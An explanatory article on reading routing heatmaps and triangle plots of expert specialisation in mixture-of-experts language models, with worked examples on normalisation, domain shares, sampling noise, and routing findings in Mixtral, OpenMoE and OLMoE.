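# What routing heatmaps and triangle plots show about expert specialisation in mixture-of-experts language models

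## How a routing heatmap is made

A mixture-of-experts language model is a type of transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, a token has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the token in its context. An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward network, which processes every hidden state. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token.

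A mixture-of-experts design lets a model hold far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Chen and Yao (2026) analysed in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, has 40 layers of 256 experts, and its router selects 8 per layer for each token. The experts hold about 90% of the model's 35.9 billion parameters, and each token uses about 3% of them.

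A routing heatmap is a grid with a row for each kind of text and a column for each expert. A cell is darker when the router sends more of that text to that expert. Researchers use the grid to look for a division of labour, such as an expert for Chinese or a group of experts for mathematics. The grid shows only which text each expert receives, not what the expert has learned to do with it.

### Inside the layer

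The router is a matrix W with one row of numbers per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state x gives one score per expert, h = Wx. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

Under top-k routing the k experts with the highest probabilities run and the rest stay idle. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

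y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) set out this form in *Switch Transformers*, where they reduced k to 1. Suppose a layer has four experts and the scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of about .61, .22, .08 and .08. With k = 1, only the first expert runs, and its output is multiplied by .61. With k = 2, the second expert also runs, and its output is multiplied by .22. Many newer models, including Qwen3.6, rescale the selected weights to add up to 1, which here would make them .73 and .27. Rescaling changes how strongly each expert contributes but not which experts are selected, so it doesn't affect a map of selections.

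Some models add one or more shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed them in their present form to keep several routed experts from each learning the same common knowledge. A shared expert could hold that knowledge once and free the others to specialise. When Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) built OLMoE, a fully open model with 64 experts per layer and top-8 routing, they tried turning one routed expert into a shared one, but got slightly worse results and left it out. Heatmaps leave out shared experts, whose columns would be uniformly dark because every token passes through them.

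Left to itself, a router tends to send everything to a few favourites. In a trial run without any correction, Muennighoff and colleagues watched all the tokens in the first layer go to a single expert. A second expert later picked up some of the traffic, and the others stayed close to idle. The usual remedy is load balancing, an extra term in the training loss:

L = N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, summed over all N experts

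Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the same tokens. If both are even across experts, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/N and L is 1. If every token goes to one expert with full certainty, L is N. L can be differentiated through Pᵢ but not through fᵢ, which comes from a hard selection. The gradient with respect to Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so training pushes hardest against the probabilities of the busiest experts. Fedus and colleagues multiplied the term by 0.01 before adding it to the language-modelling loss, which was enough to even out the load without overwhelming the main objective. The OLMoE team used the same weight. With k selections per token, the fractions add up to k, so *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) divides by k to keep L at 1 when the load is even.

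Training can also balance the load across experts with little or no loss term. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adds a bias to each expert's score. The training procedure raises the bias when the expert gets less than the average load and lowers it when the expert gets more. The top-k rule then applies to score plus bias, so an expert can be selected without having one of the k highest scores.

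Neither method includes a term for subject or language. The effect on specialisation depends on which tokens the balancing covers, as discussed in a later section.

### From text to grid

To make the map, a researcher first needs labelled texts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, used 1,000 samples each of English, Chinese and mathematics that their models had not seen in training. Chen and Yao used about 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia articles and Python code. The researcher attaches a hook to every router and runs the model over these texts without training it. A hook is a few lines of code that copy a component's output as the model runs. This produces a log of the experts selected for each token at each layer, with their probabilities.

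Then comes counting. For one layer, one domain and one expert, the count is the number of the domain's tokens that selected the expert. (In some models this slightly overstates the work done. Switch Transformers capped the number of tokens an expert could take per batch, and the overflow, typically under 1%, skipped the layer. OLMoE has no cap.)

Raw counts depend on how much text was used, so papers normalise them, though not all in the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the domain, so each cell is the fraction of the domain's tokens for which the expert is among the k selected. Since every token selects k experts, each row adds up to k, which for OLMoE means 800%. If all N experts were equally likely to be selected, each would have an equal share of that total, k/N. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on low-rank routers, proves this in one line. This chance level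 is 8/64, or 12.5%, for OLMoE.

Dividing again by k gives the routing share, P(expert | domain), which is the fraction of the domain's selections that go to the expert. Routing shares add up to 1 across the row, and their chance level is 1/N. A token can select a given expert only once among its k selections, so the largest possible share is 1/k, which an expert reaches if every token selects it.

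| Model | Experts per layer (N) | Selected (k) | Chance level as fraction of tokens (k/N) | Chance level as routing share (1/N) | Highest possible routing share (1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | 0.78% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 0.39% | 12.5% |

Confusing the two scales can lead to a serious misreading. In the OLMoE row, 12.5% means on one scale that the expert gets no more of the domain than chance would give it, and on the other that it gets every token. *MODE* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressing models that handle images as well as text, contains a milder case. Its bar charts for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B have peaks above 25%, while its heatmap of the same model shows much smaller differences, and an appendix explains that the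 two figures have different denominators. A gap of 8 percentage points in the heatmap is large, because the even level on that scale is 0.78%.

Chance level marks even use and isn't a significance test, so a cell can differ from it just because the sample was small. Chen and Yao checked for this with half a million tokens per domain, where even use would give each of the 256 experts nearly 16,000 selections per layer. They measured the difference between the Wikipedia and code rows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and got 0.258 on average. Redrawing samples of the same size from within a single domain gave 0.00003. This method treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring words in a document are related, so the true noise is probably larger. It would have to be thousands of times larger to matter here. Sampling noise is a real concern for a map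 drawn from a few hundred sentences.

### Selections and probabilities

Some heatmaps show the router's probabilities, averaged over the domain's tokens, rather than its selections. The two measures are nearly the same when a model has few experts and a confident router, but they can differ a great deal in a model with hundreds of experts. Chen and Yao found that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the eight selected experts together hold only 18% of the probability on Wikipedia text. The other 82% goes to 248 experts that don't process the token, but an average of probabilities still includes it.

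A map of selections and a map of averaged probabilities can look very different for the same layer. Suppose a layer has two experts and top-1 routing, and the router gives them probabilities of .51 and .49 for every English token, and .49 and .51 for every Chinese token. The map of selections shows a perfect split, with all the English in one column and all the Chinese in the other, while the map of averaged probabilities shows two almost identical rows. Only the map of selections shows which text the experts receive. The map of averaged probabilities shows how strongly the router prefers one expert to another, so low contrast in it is poor evidence that the experts see the same text.

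Papers don't always make clear which of these they plot. Li and colleagues describe their cells as average activation probabilities, scaled so that each row adds up to 1. A plain average over all experts would add up to 1 without scaling, so it is unclear whether their average includes the unselected experts. *What Gets Activated* (2026) plots a score that weights activations by certainty, and Muennighoff and colleagues also count only each token's highest-scoring expert, which lowers OLMoE's chance level to 1/64.

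### A layer with four experts

A real map can have 64 columns, so this example uses an invented layer with four experts, A to D, and top-1 routing (k = 1). Each expert's routing share then equals the fraction of tokens sent to it, and the chance level is .25.

| Routing share | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .60 | .25 | .05 | .10 |
| Chinese | .05 | .25 | .60 | .10 |
| Maths | .10 | .25 | .05 | .60 |

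Each row shows how one domain's tokens are divided among the experts. Of 1,000 English tokens, 600 go to A, which is 2.4 times the chance level of 250. B gets 250, D gets 100 and C gets 50. In the Chinese row, C is the darkest cell and A the palest. In the maths row, D gets 600 of every 1,000 tokens. B's share is .25 in all three rows, so a token's domain doesn't affect how likely it is to go to B.

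If the three domains supply equal numbers of tokens, experts A and B each process 25% of the total, C about 23% and D about 27%. The load is nearly even, although three of the four columns vary a lot between domains. Working out from a column where an expert's tokens come from also requires the size of each domain. This calculation gives the domain share, which leads to the triangle plot in the next section.

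The .60 in the cell for English and expert A is an average, so quite different routing patterns could give the cell the same shade. Expert A might get about 60% of the tokens in every English document, such as the commas and common verbs, which would mean it handles particular kinds of token. Or it might get every token in 60% of the English documents and none in the rest, which would mean it handles a particular kind of document.

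### What the mapmaker chooses

Researchers choose the labels that define a heatmap's rows. Li and colleagues labelled the same training corpus in two ways, once with 3 domains and once with 49, splitting English and Chinese into 24 topics each. Nothing in the model determines which labelling is right. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialisation, reports that different coding tasks use distinct groups of experts in one Qwen3 model, so a single "code" row blends patterns that a finer heatmap would separate. The English row above could also blend different patterns. Its .60 at expert A could be the average of .90 for news and .30 for fiction, if each made up half of the English text.

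The choice of colour scale also affects how a heatmap looks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the .60 cells of the example are a medium shade and everything else is pale. On a scale that reaches its darkest shade at .25, A and B look identical in the English row. Scaling each layer separately can make a nearly flat layer look as patterned as a sharply divided one. A heatmap also doesn't show the chance level unless its author assigns it a particular colour. The simplest fix is to draw a line at that level, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in grey in their plots of OLMoE.

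A full heatmap of a large model has thousands of columns, so papers choose which layers to print. The main heatmap in *MODE* covers the first 16 of 48 layers and the first 48 of 128 experts, one eighth of the grid. This sample is small, but its selection did not depend on the values in the cells. Li and colleagues printed layers 0, 4 and 14 of 16 as representative. Scrambling the router did the most damage in these layers, so they probably show more separation than a typical layer would. Both papers give the complete grid in an appendix, which is worth checking because the impression a heatmap gives can depend on which layer is shown. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the divergence between Wikipedia text and code is 0.135 in the first layer and 0.338 in the last.

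The order of the columns is arbitrary. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that shuffling the experts leaves the layer's function unchanged, provided that the rows of the router move with them and no two scores are tied. The same experts still process the same tokens with the same weights, and the order in which their outputs are added doesn't matter. In the example, C and D could swap names, and the dark cells of the English, Chinese and maths rows would then be in columns A, D and C. A neat diagonal or smooth gradient in a published map may come only from how the columns were sorted.

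For the same reason, expert 3 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 3 in the next. They are separate networks behind separate routers, so a dark vertical stripe across several layers is not evidence that one specialist is working in all of them. Chen and Yao compared the 64 most-used expert numbers in different layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where chance alone would give an overlap of .250. Attention carries information between tokens, and each layer of this model uses either full attention or a linear kind that takes less compute. The overlap was close to chance for pairs of linear-attention layers (.258) and for mixed pairs (.251). It was higher for pairs of full-attention layers (.309), and Chen and Yao offer no mechanism for the excess.

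## How a triangle plot separates specialists from generalists

The heatmap shows how each domain's tokens divide among the experts. To identify specialists, a researcher needs the domain share, P(domain | expert), which is the fraction of an expert's tokens that come from a given domain. A triangle plot shows each expert as a dot, positioned by its shares for three domains. Li and colleagues drew such plots for English, Chinese and mathematics, and interpreted dots near the corners as specialists and dots near the centre as generalists.

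### From rows to columns

Bayes' rule converts routing shares into domain shares:

P(domain | expert) = P(expert | domain) × P(domain) / Σ P(expert | d) P(d), summed over all domains d

P(domain) is the fraction of the sample's tokens that come from that domain. If the sample has 1,000 tokens from each domain, expert A from the four-expert example receives 600 English tokens, 50 Chinese and 100 maths, or 750 in total. Its domain shares are 600/750 = .80 for English, .07 for Chinese and .13 for maths.

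When the domains are the same size, P(domain) cancels and the calculation reduces to dividing each column of the heatmap by its sum. The number of experts selected per token, k, also cancels, so the result is the same whether the heatmap's cells are routing shares or fractions of tokens.

| Expert | English | Chinese | Maths | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .80 | .07 | .13 | .13 | .12 |
| B | .33 | .33 | .33 | .50 | .29 |
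| C | .07 | .86 | .07 | .89 | .06 |
| D | .125 | .125 | .75 | .50 | .65 |

Papers use similar names for the two directions. Muennighoff and colleagues use "domain specialization" for the value in a heatmap cell, not for a domain share. An expert that processed every token in every domain would score 100% on their measure in all three domains, but its domain shares would be a third each, which makes it a perfect generalist.

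### Placing the dots

The three shares add up to 1, so any two of them fix the third and a flat drawing can hold all three. Put the English corner at (0, 0), the Chinese corner at (1, 0) and the maths corner at (1/2, √3/2), which makes a triangle with equal sides. The plotting rule, which MathWorld's *Ternary Diagram* gives for the same three corners, is:

x = Chinese + maths/2

y = (√3/2) × maths

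This is an average of the corners, weighted by the domain shares. For D, x is .125 + .375 = .50, and y is .866 × .75 = .65. The last two columns of the table give each expert's position. A lies close to the English corner, C close to the Chinese corner, D most of the way up to the maths corner, and B exactly in the centre.

Dots on a line parallel to one side all have the same share of the domain at the opposite corner, so dots at the same height have the same share of maths. Dots on a line drawn from a corner all have the same ratio of the other two domains. B and D both lie on the vertical line below the maths corner because each gets equal amounts of English and Chinese.

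The average position of a layer's dots, weighted by the number of tokens each expert handles, matches the mix of domains in the sample. If the sample has equal numbers of maths, English and Chinese tokens, that average is at the centre of the triangle. A layer can't have all its dots in the maths corner, because its experts must also handle the English and Chinese tokens.

### When the domains differ in size

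Li and colleagues trained their models on a mix of 40% English, 40% Chinese and 20% maths. Suppose a researcher used the same mix to draw the plot for the invented layer, with 400 English tokens, 400 Chinese and 200 maths. Expert B still takes a quarter of the tokens from each domain, so it receives 100 English, 100 Chinese and 50 maths. Its domain shares are .40/.40/.20, and its dot moves down from the centre to (.50, .17). Expert D receives 40 English tokens, 40 Chinese and 120 maths, so its maths share falls from .75 to .60.

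Halving the amount of maths relative to the other domains doesn't change the router or the heatmap, but it moves every dot in the triangle plot directly away from the maths corner. The dots move in that direction because each expert's ratio of English to Chinese stays the same.

A generalist sits at the point that matches the mix of domains, which is the centre only when the domains have equal weight. An expert at the centre of the 40/40/20 plot would be a mild maths specialist, because it would receive twice as large a fraction of the maths tokens as of the English ones.

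Dividing each domain share by the domain's share of all tokens corrects for this. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, call the result the expert routing preference:

routing preference = P(domain | expert) / P(domain)

A value of 1 means that the domain makes up the same share of the expert's tokens as it does of the whole sample. By Bayes' rule, the value also equals P(expert | domain) / P(expert), which is the probability that a token from that domain reaches the expert, divided by the probability that a token drawn at random from the whole sample does.

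| Expert | Domain shares, equal mix | Domain shares, 40/40/20 mix | Routing preference, 40/40/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .80 / .07 / .13 | .86 / .07 / .07 | 2.1 / 0.18 / 0.36 |
| B | .33 / .33 / .33 | .40 / .40 / .20 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| C | .07 / .86 / .07 | .07 / .89 / .04 | 0.19 / 2.2 / 0.19 |
| D | .125 / .125 / .75 | .20 / .20 / .60 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 3.0 |

(Each cell gives English, Chinese and maths in that order.)

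B stays at 1 for every domain under any mix, and D's preference for maths comes out at .60/.20 = 3.0.

The corrected preferences still depend on the mix of domains in the sample. D's preference for maths would fall from 3.0 to 2.25 in the equal mix, because preference is measured against the whole sample, which would then contain more maths. The highest possible preference is 1/P(domain), which an expert reaches when it receives only that domain. This ceiling is 5 for maths, which makes up 20% of tokens, and 2.5 for English, which makes up 40%. A's 2.1 for English is therefore closer to pure specialisation than D's 3.0 for maths. The ceiling is 100 for a domain that makes up 1% of the sample, so the largest preferences in a paper will tend to be for its rarest domains.

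The ratio between two of an expert's preferences doesn't depend on the mix. D's preference for maths is 6 times its preference for English in both samples. Dividing the three preferences by their sum therefore recovers the domain shares of an equal mix. For D, dividing 0.5, 0.5 and 3.0 by their sum of 4 gives 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75. A researcher with a lopsided sample can use these shares to redraw the plot with the generalists in the centre.

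*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses a different baseline, measuring how far an expert's use in one domain exceeds its average use in the others. For D, this compares .60 with .10, and the size of the maths sample no longer matters. The paper finds that real experts are used in several domains, but more in some than in others. On a triangle plot, their dots would lie away from both the centre and the corners.

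Uncorrected domain shares are still useful if the sample has the same mix as the training data, because they then estimate what the expert was learning from towards the end of training. With a 40/40/20 mix, two fifths of D's tokens are not maths, and its weights have adapted to those tokens as well.

Anyone publishing a triangle plot should therefore report how they weighted the domains. Li and colleagues don't. They used the same number of texts from each domain, which gives equal numbers of tokens only if the texts are about equally long.

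### Rarely selected experts

Each domain share is an estimate based on the tokens the expert received. If the tokens are independent, the standard error of a share p measured on n tokens is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an expert with a true share of 1/3 that received 30 tokens, the standard error is about .09, so a measured share anywhere from .16 to .51 would be unsurprising.

A true generalist belongs at the centre of the triangle, so any sampling error moves its dot outwards. If an expert receives only three tokens, there is a one in nine chance that they all come from the same domain, which puts the dot exactly on a corner. With only one token, the dot is always on a corner. A layer with many nearly idle experts will therefore have dots in its corners even if routing doesn't depend on domain.

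Tokens from the same document all have the same domain label, so they are not independent, which makes the estimate even less precise. Suppose the 30 tokens came from three documents, ten from each, because the expert responds to something those documents have in common. The effective sample size is then closer to three than to 30, and the standard error is closer to .27.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, correct for small counts in a way that would also suit a triangle plot. They score each expert by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its tokens and its layer's average, using clusters of similar vocabulary instead of text domains. They then simulate an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average, and subtract its expected score. The equivalent for a triangle plot is to scatter simulated experts with the same token counts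 around the generalist's position and see which real dots lie outside the cloud. Because the simulation draws tokens independently, the cloud will be too small when tokens arrive in bursts. Resampling whole documents and recomputing the shares each time would give a more accurate cloud.

Routing preference is even less reliable when a domain is rare. An expert with 30 tokens should receive, on average, 0.3 tokens from a domain that makes up 1% of the sample, so receiving just one such token by chance gives it a preference of 3.3.

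### What one dot leaves out

A dot's position doesn't depend on how many tokens the expert handles. Suppose the example layer had a fifth expert, X, which took over from D 0.1% of all English tokens, 0.1% of all Chinese tokens and 0.8% of all maths tokens. X's domain shares would be .10/.10/.80, which would put it closer to the maths corner than D, even though D would still handle 59% of the maths tokens. Making each dot's area proportional to the expert's token count would show this difference, and would make the dots most likely to be in a corner by accident less prominent.

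The plot also leaves out every domain that isn't one of its corners. An expert might receive 900 tokens of code, 80 of Chinese, 10 of English and 10 of maths. On the English–Chinese–maths triangle, its shares are 80% Chinese, 10% English and 10% maths, so it looks like a Chinese specialist, although Chinese makes up only 8% of what it processes. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that even if an expert fires often on Spanish text, Spanish would be a small part of what it does over a broader range of text.

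Four domains would need a tetrahedron, and more than four can't be drawn this way. One option is to merge domains until three remain, but this hides differences within the merged group. If one corner stands for "other languages" and covers ten of them, an expert for Korean alone appears at the same point as an expert that handles all ten evenly.

The other option is to replace the position with a single number, such as the entropy of the domain shares:

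H = −Σ P(d | expert) log₂ P(d | expert), summed over the domains

Entropy is zero for an expert with only one domain and highest when the shares are equal. In the equal mix, B has the maximum for three domains, 1.58 bits. D has 1.06, A has 0.91 and C has 0.73. Entropy can be computed for any number of domains, but unlike a triangle plot, it doesn't show which domain has the largest share. D would have the same entropy if its 75% were Chinese.

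Entropy also has the same trouble with unequal domains as the triangle. In the 40/40/20 mix, B drops to 1.52 bits and looks slightly specialised. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's domain shares and the sample's mix avoids this. It is the average logarithm of the routing preference, weighted by the domain shares:

KL = Σ P(d | expert) log₂ [P(d | expert) / P(d)], summed over the domains

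B scores 0 under any mix, and D scores 0.55 bits in the 40/40/20 sample.

Many published summaries describe how a domain's tokens spread over the experts, rather than how an expert's tokens divide among domains. The routing entropy in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) measures how widely a language's tokens spread over the experts. *DBES* uses a Kullback–Leibler score to measure how strongly a single domain favours particular experts. Both measures condense a row of the heatmap, and a row can't identify a specialist. If English, Chinese and maths each sent 90% of their tokens to expert A, all three rows would look highly concentrated even though A would be a generalist. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* raises this objection to one of its own per-domain measures, and avoids the problem by comparing the domains within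 each expert.

### From position to function

Experts that do quite different things can end up in the same place on a triangle plot. A dot firmly in the maths corner therefore doesn't show that the expert stores the model's knowledge of mathematics, even when the sample is large and the domains have equal weight.

An expert might, for example, process only digits. If digits make up 1% of English tokens, 1% of Chinese tokens and 18% of maths tokens, its domain shares are .05/.05/.90. It would sit closer to the maths corner than D, even though it holds no mathematical knowledge. In general, an expert that takes all the tokens of one kind, and only those, will have domain shares proportional to how common that kind is in each domain.

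A triangle plot also counts every selection equally, but Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert's output may be close to zero. To find the tokens on which an expert has a large effect, they multiply the length of its output vector by the router's weight.

The knowledge may be stored outside the corner expert. With top-8 routing, seven other experts process each token the corner expert receives, as do the attention layers and any shared experts. Even in the example, with one expert per token, 40% of the maths tokens never reach D, so other parts of the model must process them.

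Routing and content seem to be somewhat linked. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* looked for individual neurons specialised in one domain, and found that experts with unusually many neurons for a domain tend to receive more text from that domain. The median correlations, corrected for how often each expert runs, were between 0.16 and 0.38, depending on the model. These correlations are too weak to infer what a particular expert contains from the position of its dot.

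A dot exactly on the side between English and Chinese belongs to an expert that received no maths tokens. We can safely conclude that disabling this expert would leave the model's output unchanged on the maths texts in the sample, though not necessarily on others. Muennighoff and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a zero in their heatmap.

An expert in the centre may have a narrow job rather than a broad one like handling general knowledge or grammar. For example, an expert might only close brackets. If closing brackets make up 2% of the tokens in all three domains, its domain shares are a third each and its dot coincides with B's. If they are three times as common in maths as in the other two domains, the shares become .20/.20/.60 and the dot moves well towards the maths corner, although the expert still does the same job. An expert could also reach the centre by doing three unrelated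 jobs, one for each domain.

Real models contain narrow experts of this kind. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) assigns 21 of the 128 experts in one layer to "text form", which covers punctuation, delimiters and document structure. Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert that mainly promotes closing braces in LaTeX, though the mix of vocabulary it receives is close to its layer's average.

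## Mixtral and OLMoE: two models with opposite maps

In January 2024, Mixtral 8x7B's developers looked for experts that specialise by subject and found almost none. In September 2024, OLMoE's developers mapped how both models route the same texts. Some of OLMoE's experts received one kind of text far more often than chance would predict, while Mixtral again spread each kind almost evenly across its experts. The developers of a third model, OpenMoE, had already proposed that routers sort tokens by word, regardless of subject. If so, the differences between subjects on these maps mostly reflect differences in vocabulary.

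### January 2024: Mixtral's flat map

The French company Mistral released Mixtral on 11 December 2023. The model has 32 layers of 8 experts each and routes each token to 2 experts per layer. A month later, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) tested its routing in *Mixtral of Experts*, using text from the Pile, a public collection drawn from many sources. They used eight subsets: arXiv papers, biomedical abstracts, philosophy papers, GitHub code, Stack Exchange posts, English Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books and DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises. For the first layer, a middle one and the last (layers 0, 15 and 31), they plotted the share of each subset's selections that went to each expert, with a dashed line at 1/8 marking even use.

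Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by topic. In all three layers, the distribution of tokens across experts was nearly the same for arXiv papers, which are full of LaTeX markup, as for biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics differed slightly, mostly in the first and last layers, which they attributed to its artificial and narrow language. Hidden states in those two layers are closely tied to the input and output tokens, so a text with unusual tokens should stand out most there.

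Jiang and colleagues also coloured individual tokens by expert in samples of code, mathematics and English. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often did. The routing seemed to them to follow syntax more than subject.

Neighbouring tokens often shared an expert too. The table gives the range over the eight subsets.

| Layer | Same first choice (chance 12.5%) | At least one expert in common (chance 46%) |
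|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

(The 46% comes from the chance that a token's two experts both differ from its neighbour's two, which is 6/8 × 5/7, or 54%.)

Mixtral's routing is therefore far from random, even though its domain map is flat. If every expert received an eighth of the tokens and neighbouring tokens were routed independently, their first-choice experts would match 12.5% of the time. In layer 15 they match about twice as often. Neighbouring tokens must share something that affects the router, such as belonging to the same phrase. It occurs about equally in all eight subsets, so a map with one row per subset can't show it.

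The choice of subsets may also matter. NVIDIA ran Mixtral on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and found that abstract algebra, professional law and world religions used distinct groups of experts in the deeper layers. But exam questions in one subject repeat a lot of vocabulary, which could explain this result. A flat map can also hide finer structure, as Lasy and colleagues found in 2026 when they repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b (discussed in a later section).

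### February 2024: OpenMoE and routing by token

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open models from scratch. Each mixture-of-experts layer in the main model sends every token to 2 of its 32 experts and through a shared feed-forward network. Its domain map was nearly flat too. Expert 21 was selected slightly more often for code and expert 10 for books, but the rest showed little difference between the sources in RedPajama, an open training corpus. Routing also differed little among four programming languages.

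The pattern was clearer for twelve versions of the same TED talks in different languages and scripts. Simplified and traditional Chinese both favoured experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean both favoured expert 14. The tokens could explain this contrast, since OpenMoE's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and different languages mostly use different ones. The subject can't explain it, because the talks were the same.

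Xue and colleagues then followed individual tokens through varied texts. The token "ed" ends both "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another". Each token went to the same few experts almost regardless of the surrounding text, a pattern the researchers called context-independent specialisation.

Similar words were often among the tokens routed most to the same expert. Expert 31 received "can", "will" and "would", while expert 30 received "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21's top tokens included the equals sign, the line break and "and". Xue and colleagues say these are more frequent in mathematics and code, and they think this explains the expert's apparent specialisation in those domains. The argument is convincing for the equals sign and the line break, but less so for "and".

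These preferences formed early. The routing of "ed" and "an" barely changed between saved versions of the model, even though the team cut code from 52% of the training data to 15% and changed the training objective during training. Xue and colleagues suggest that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending the token elsewhere raises the loss, so the router keeps sending it to the same expert. Muennighoff and colleagues later found something similar in OLMoE. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of a layer's selections matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

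Xue and colleagues found the same link between experts and particular tokens in DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral. Researchers still disagree about how much context affects routing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes routing to the similarity of whole hidden states. A later section covers experiments that vary the context around a word.

### September 2024: OLMoE's uneven map

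When Muennighoff and colleagues released OLMoE, they mapped it and Mixtral by domain specialisation, the fraction of a domain's tokens that select a given expert. Chance on this measure is 12.5% for OLMoE and 25% for Mixtral, but chance for Mixtral is 12.5% in Jiang and colleagues' routing shares.

In OLMoE's first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of the arXiv tokens, eight times the chance level. In layer 7, arXiv and GitHub tokens went disproportionately to many of the same experts, while tokens from C4, a general web crawl, were spread much more evenly. Muennighoff and colleagues contrast distinctive domains such as arXiv, whose tokens go disproportionately to certain experts, with generic ones such as C4, which use all the experts. In Mixtral, every expert stayed close to 25% for every domain. The texts and the measure were the same for both models, so the difference between them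 must come from the models themselves.

The expert with nearly all the arXiv tokens is probably not an arXiv specialist in the sense of the triangle plot. ArXiv supplied 21 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's training data, or about 0.5%. With an even load, each expert processes 12.5% of all tokens, so arXiv would supply only about 4% of this expert's tokens (0.5/12.5). If the expert also took every token from peS2o, a larger collection of scientific papers in the training data, papers would supply only 15% of its tokens. For arXiv to supply half, the expert would have to receive about 1% of all tokens instead of 12.5%.

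Muennighoff and colleagues also defined vocabulary specialisation, which replaces the domain with a single token x from the vocabulary. For an expert E, it is:

vocabulary specialisation = occurrences of x that go to E / all occurrences of x

Here they counted only the highest-scoring expert, so chance is 1.6%. They used a sample of C4 and left out tokens that appeared fewer than ten times. These are some of the results for layer 7:

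| Expert | Examples of input tokens, with the fraction that went to the expert |
|---|---|
| 43 | Iraq (95%), Iranian (92%), Lebanon (90%) |
| 7 | Jesus (98%), God (90%), Quran (80%) |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%) |
| 4 | sq (89%), PCR (46%), median (41%) |
| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), But (38%) |

Expert 27, which handles many Cyrillic and Devanagari letters, had the highest average, about 90%. Vocabulary specialisation was stronger in later layers, where routing also depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the input token. Mixtral showed less vocabulary specialisation than OLMoE.

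Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked, because each domain has its own distribution of words. For example, Expert 4 specialises in measurements and technical abbreviations, and it receives many tokens from arXiv and GitHub but not from books. Expert 3 specialises in family words and is one of the three experts that receive the most tokens from books.

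### How word choice can draw a domain map

Suppose a router looks only at the token and ignores everything around it. The fraction of a domain's tokens that reach an expert is then:

P(expert | domain) = Σ P(token | domain) × P(expert | token), summed over the vocabulary

The second factor is the same in every domain, but the rows of the heatmap can differ a lot because the first factor depends on which words each domain uses.

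The table compares two hypothetical layers with top-1 routing. In layer 1, the router sends expert E most symbols and numbers and a tenth of all other tokens, regardless of domain. In layer 2, the router selects experts by domain, and within each domain it sends E the same fraction of every kind of token.

| Kind of token | Fraction of novels | Fraction of physics papers | Sent to E in layer 1, either domain | Sent to E in layer 2, novels | Sent to E in layer 2, physics |
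|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 70% | 50% | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Symbols and numbers | 5% | 40% | 90% | 14% | 42% |
| Other words | 25% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 42% |

In layer 1, E receives .07 + .045 + .025 = 14% of the tokens in novels and .05 + .36 + .01 = 42% of those in physics papers. The totals are the same in layer 2. On a heatmap, both layers therefore have an expert that receives three times the share of physics tokens as of fiction tokens, even though the router in layer 1 has no access to the subject.

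A control on shared tokens distinguishes the layers. The researcher keeps only tokens that are common in both domains, such as "the", "of" and the comma, and counts how often each goes to E in novels and in physics papers. In layer 1, the average is 10% in both domains, so the contrast disappears. In layer 2, it is still 14% in novels and 42% in physics papers. The average must give each token the same weight in both domains, or a difference in how often they use "of" would again affect the comparison.

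If the contrast survives this control, context affects routing, but that context may not be the text's subject. For example, a comma in a physics paper often follows a number, and the router may be responding to the number. If the contrast disappears for "the" and the comma, it could still exist for a word like "field", which means different things in physics and in a novel.

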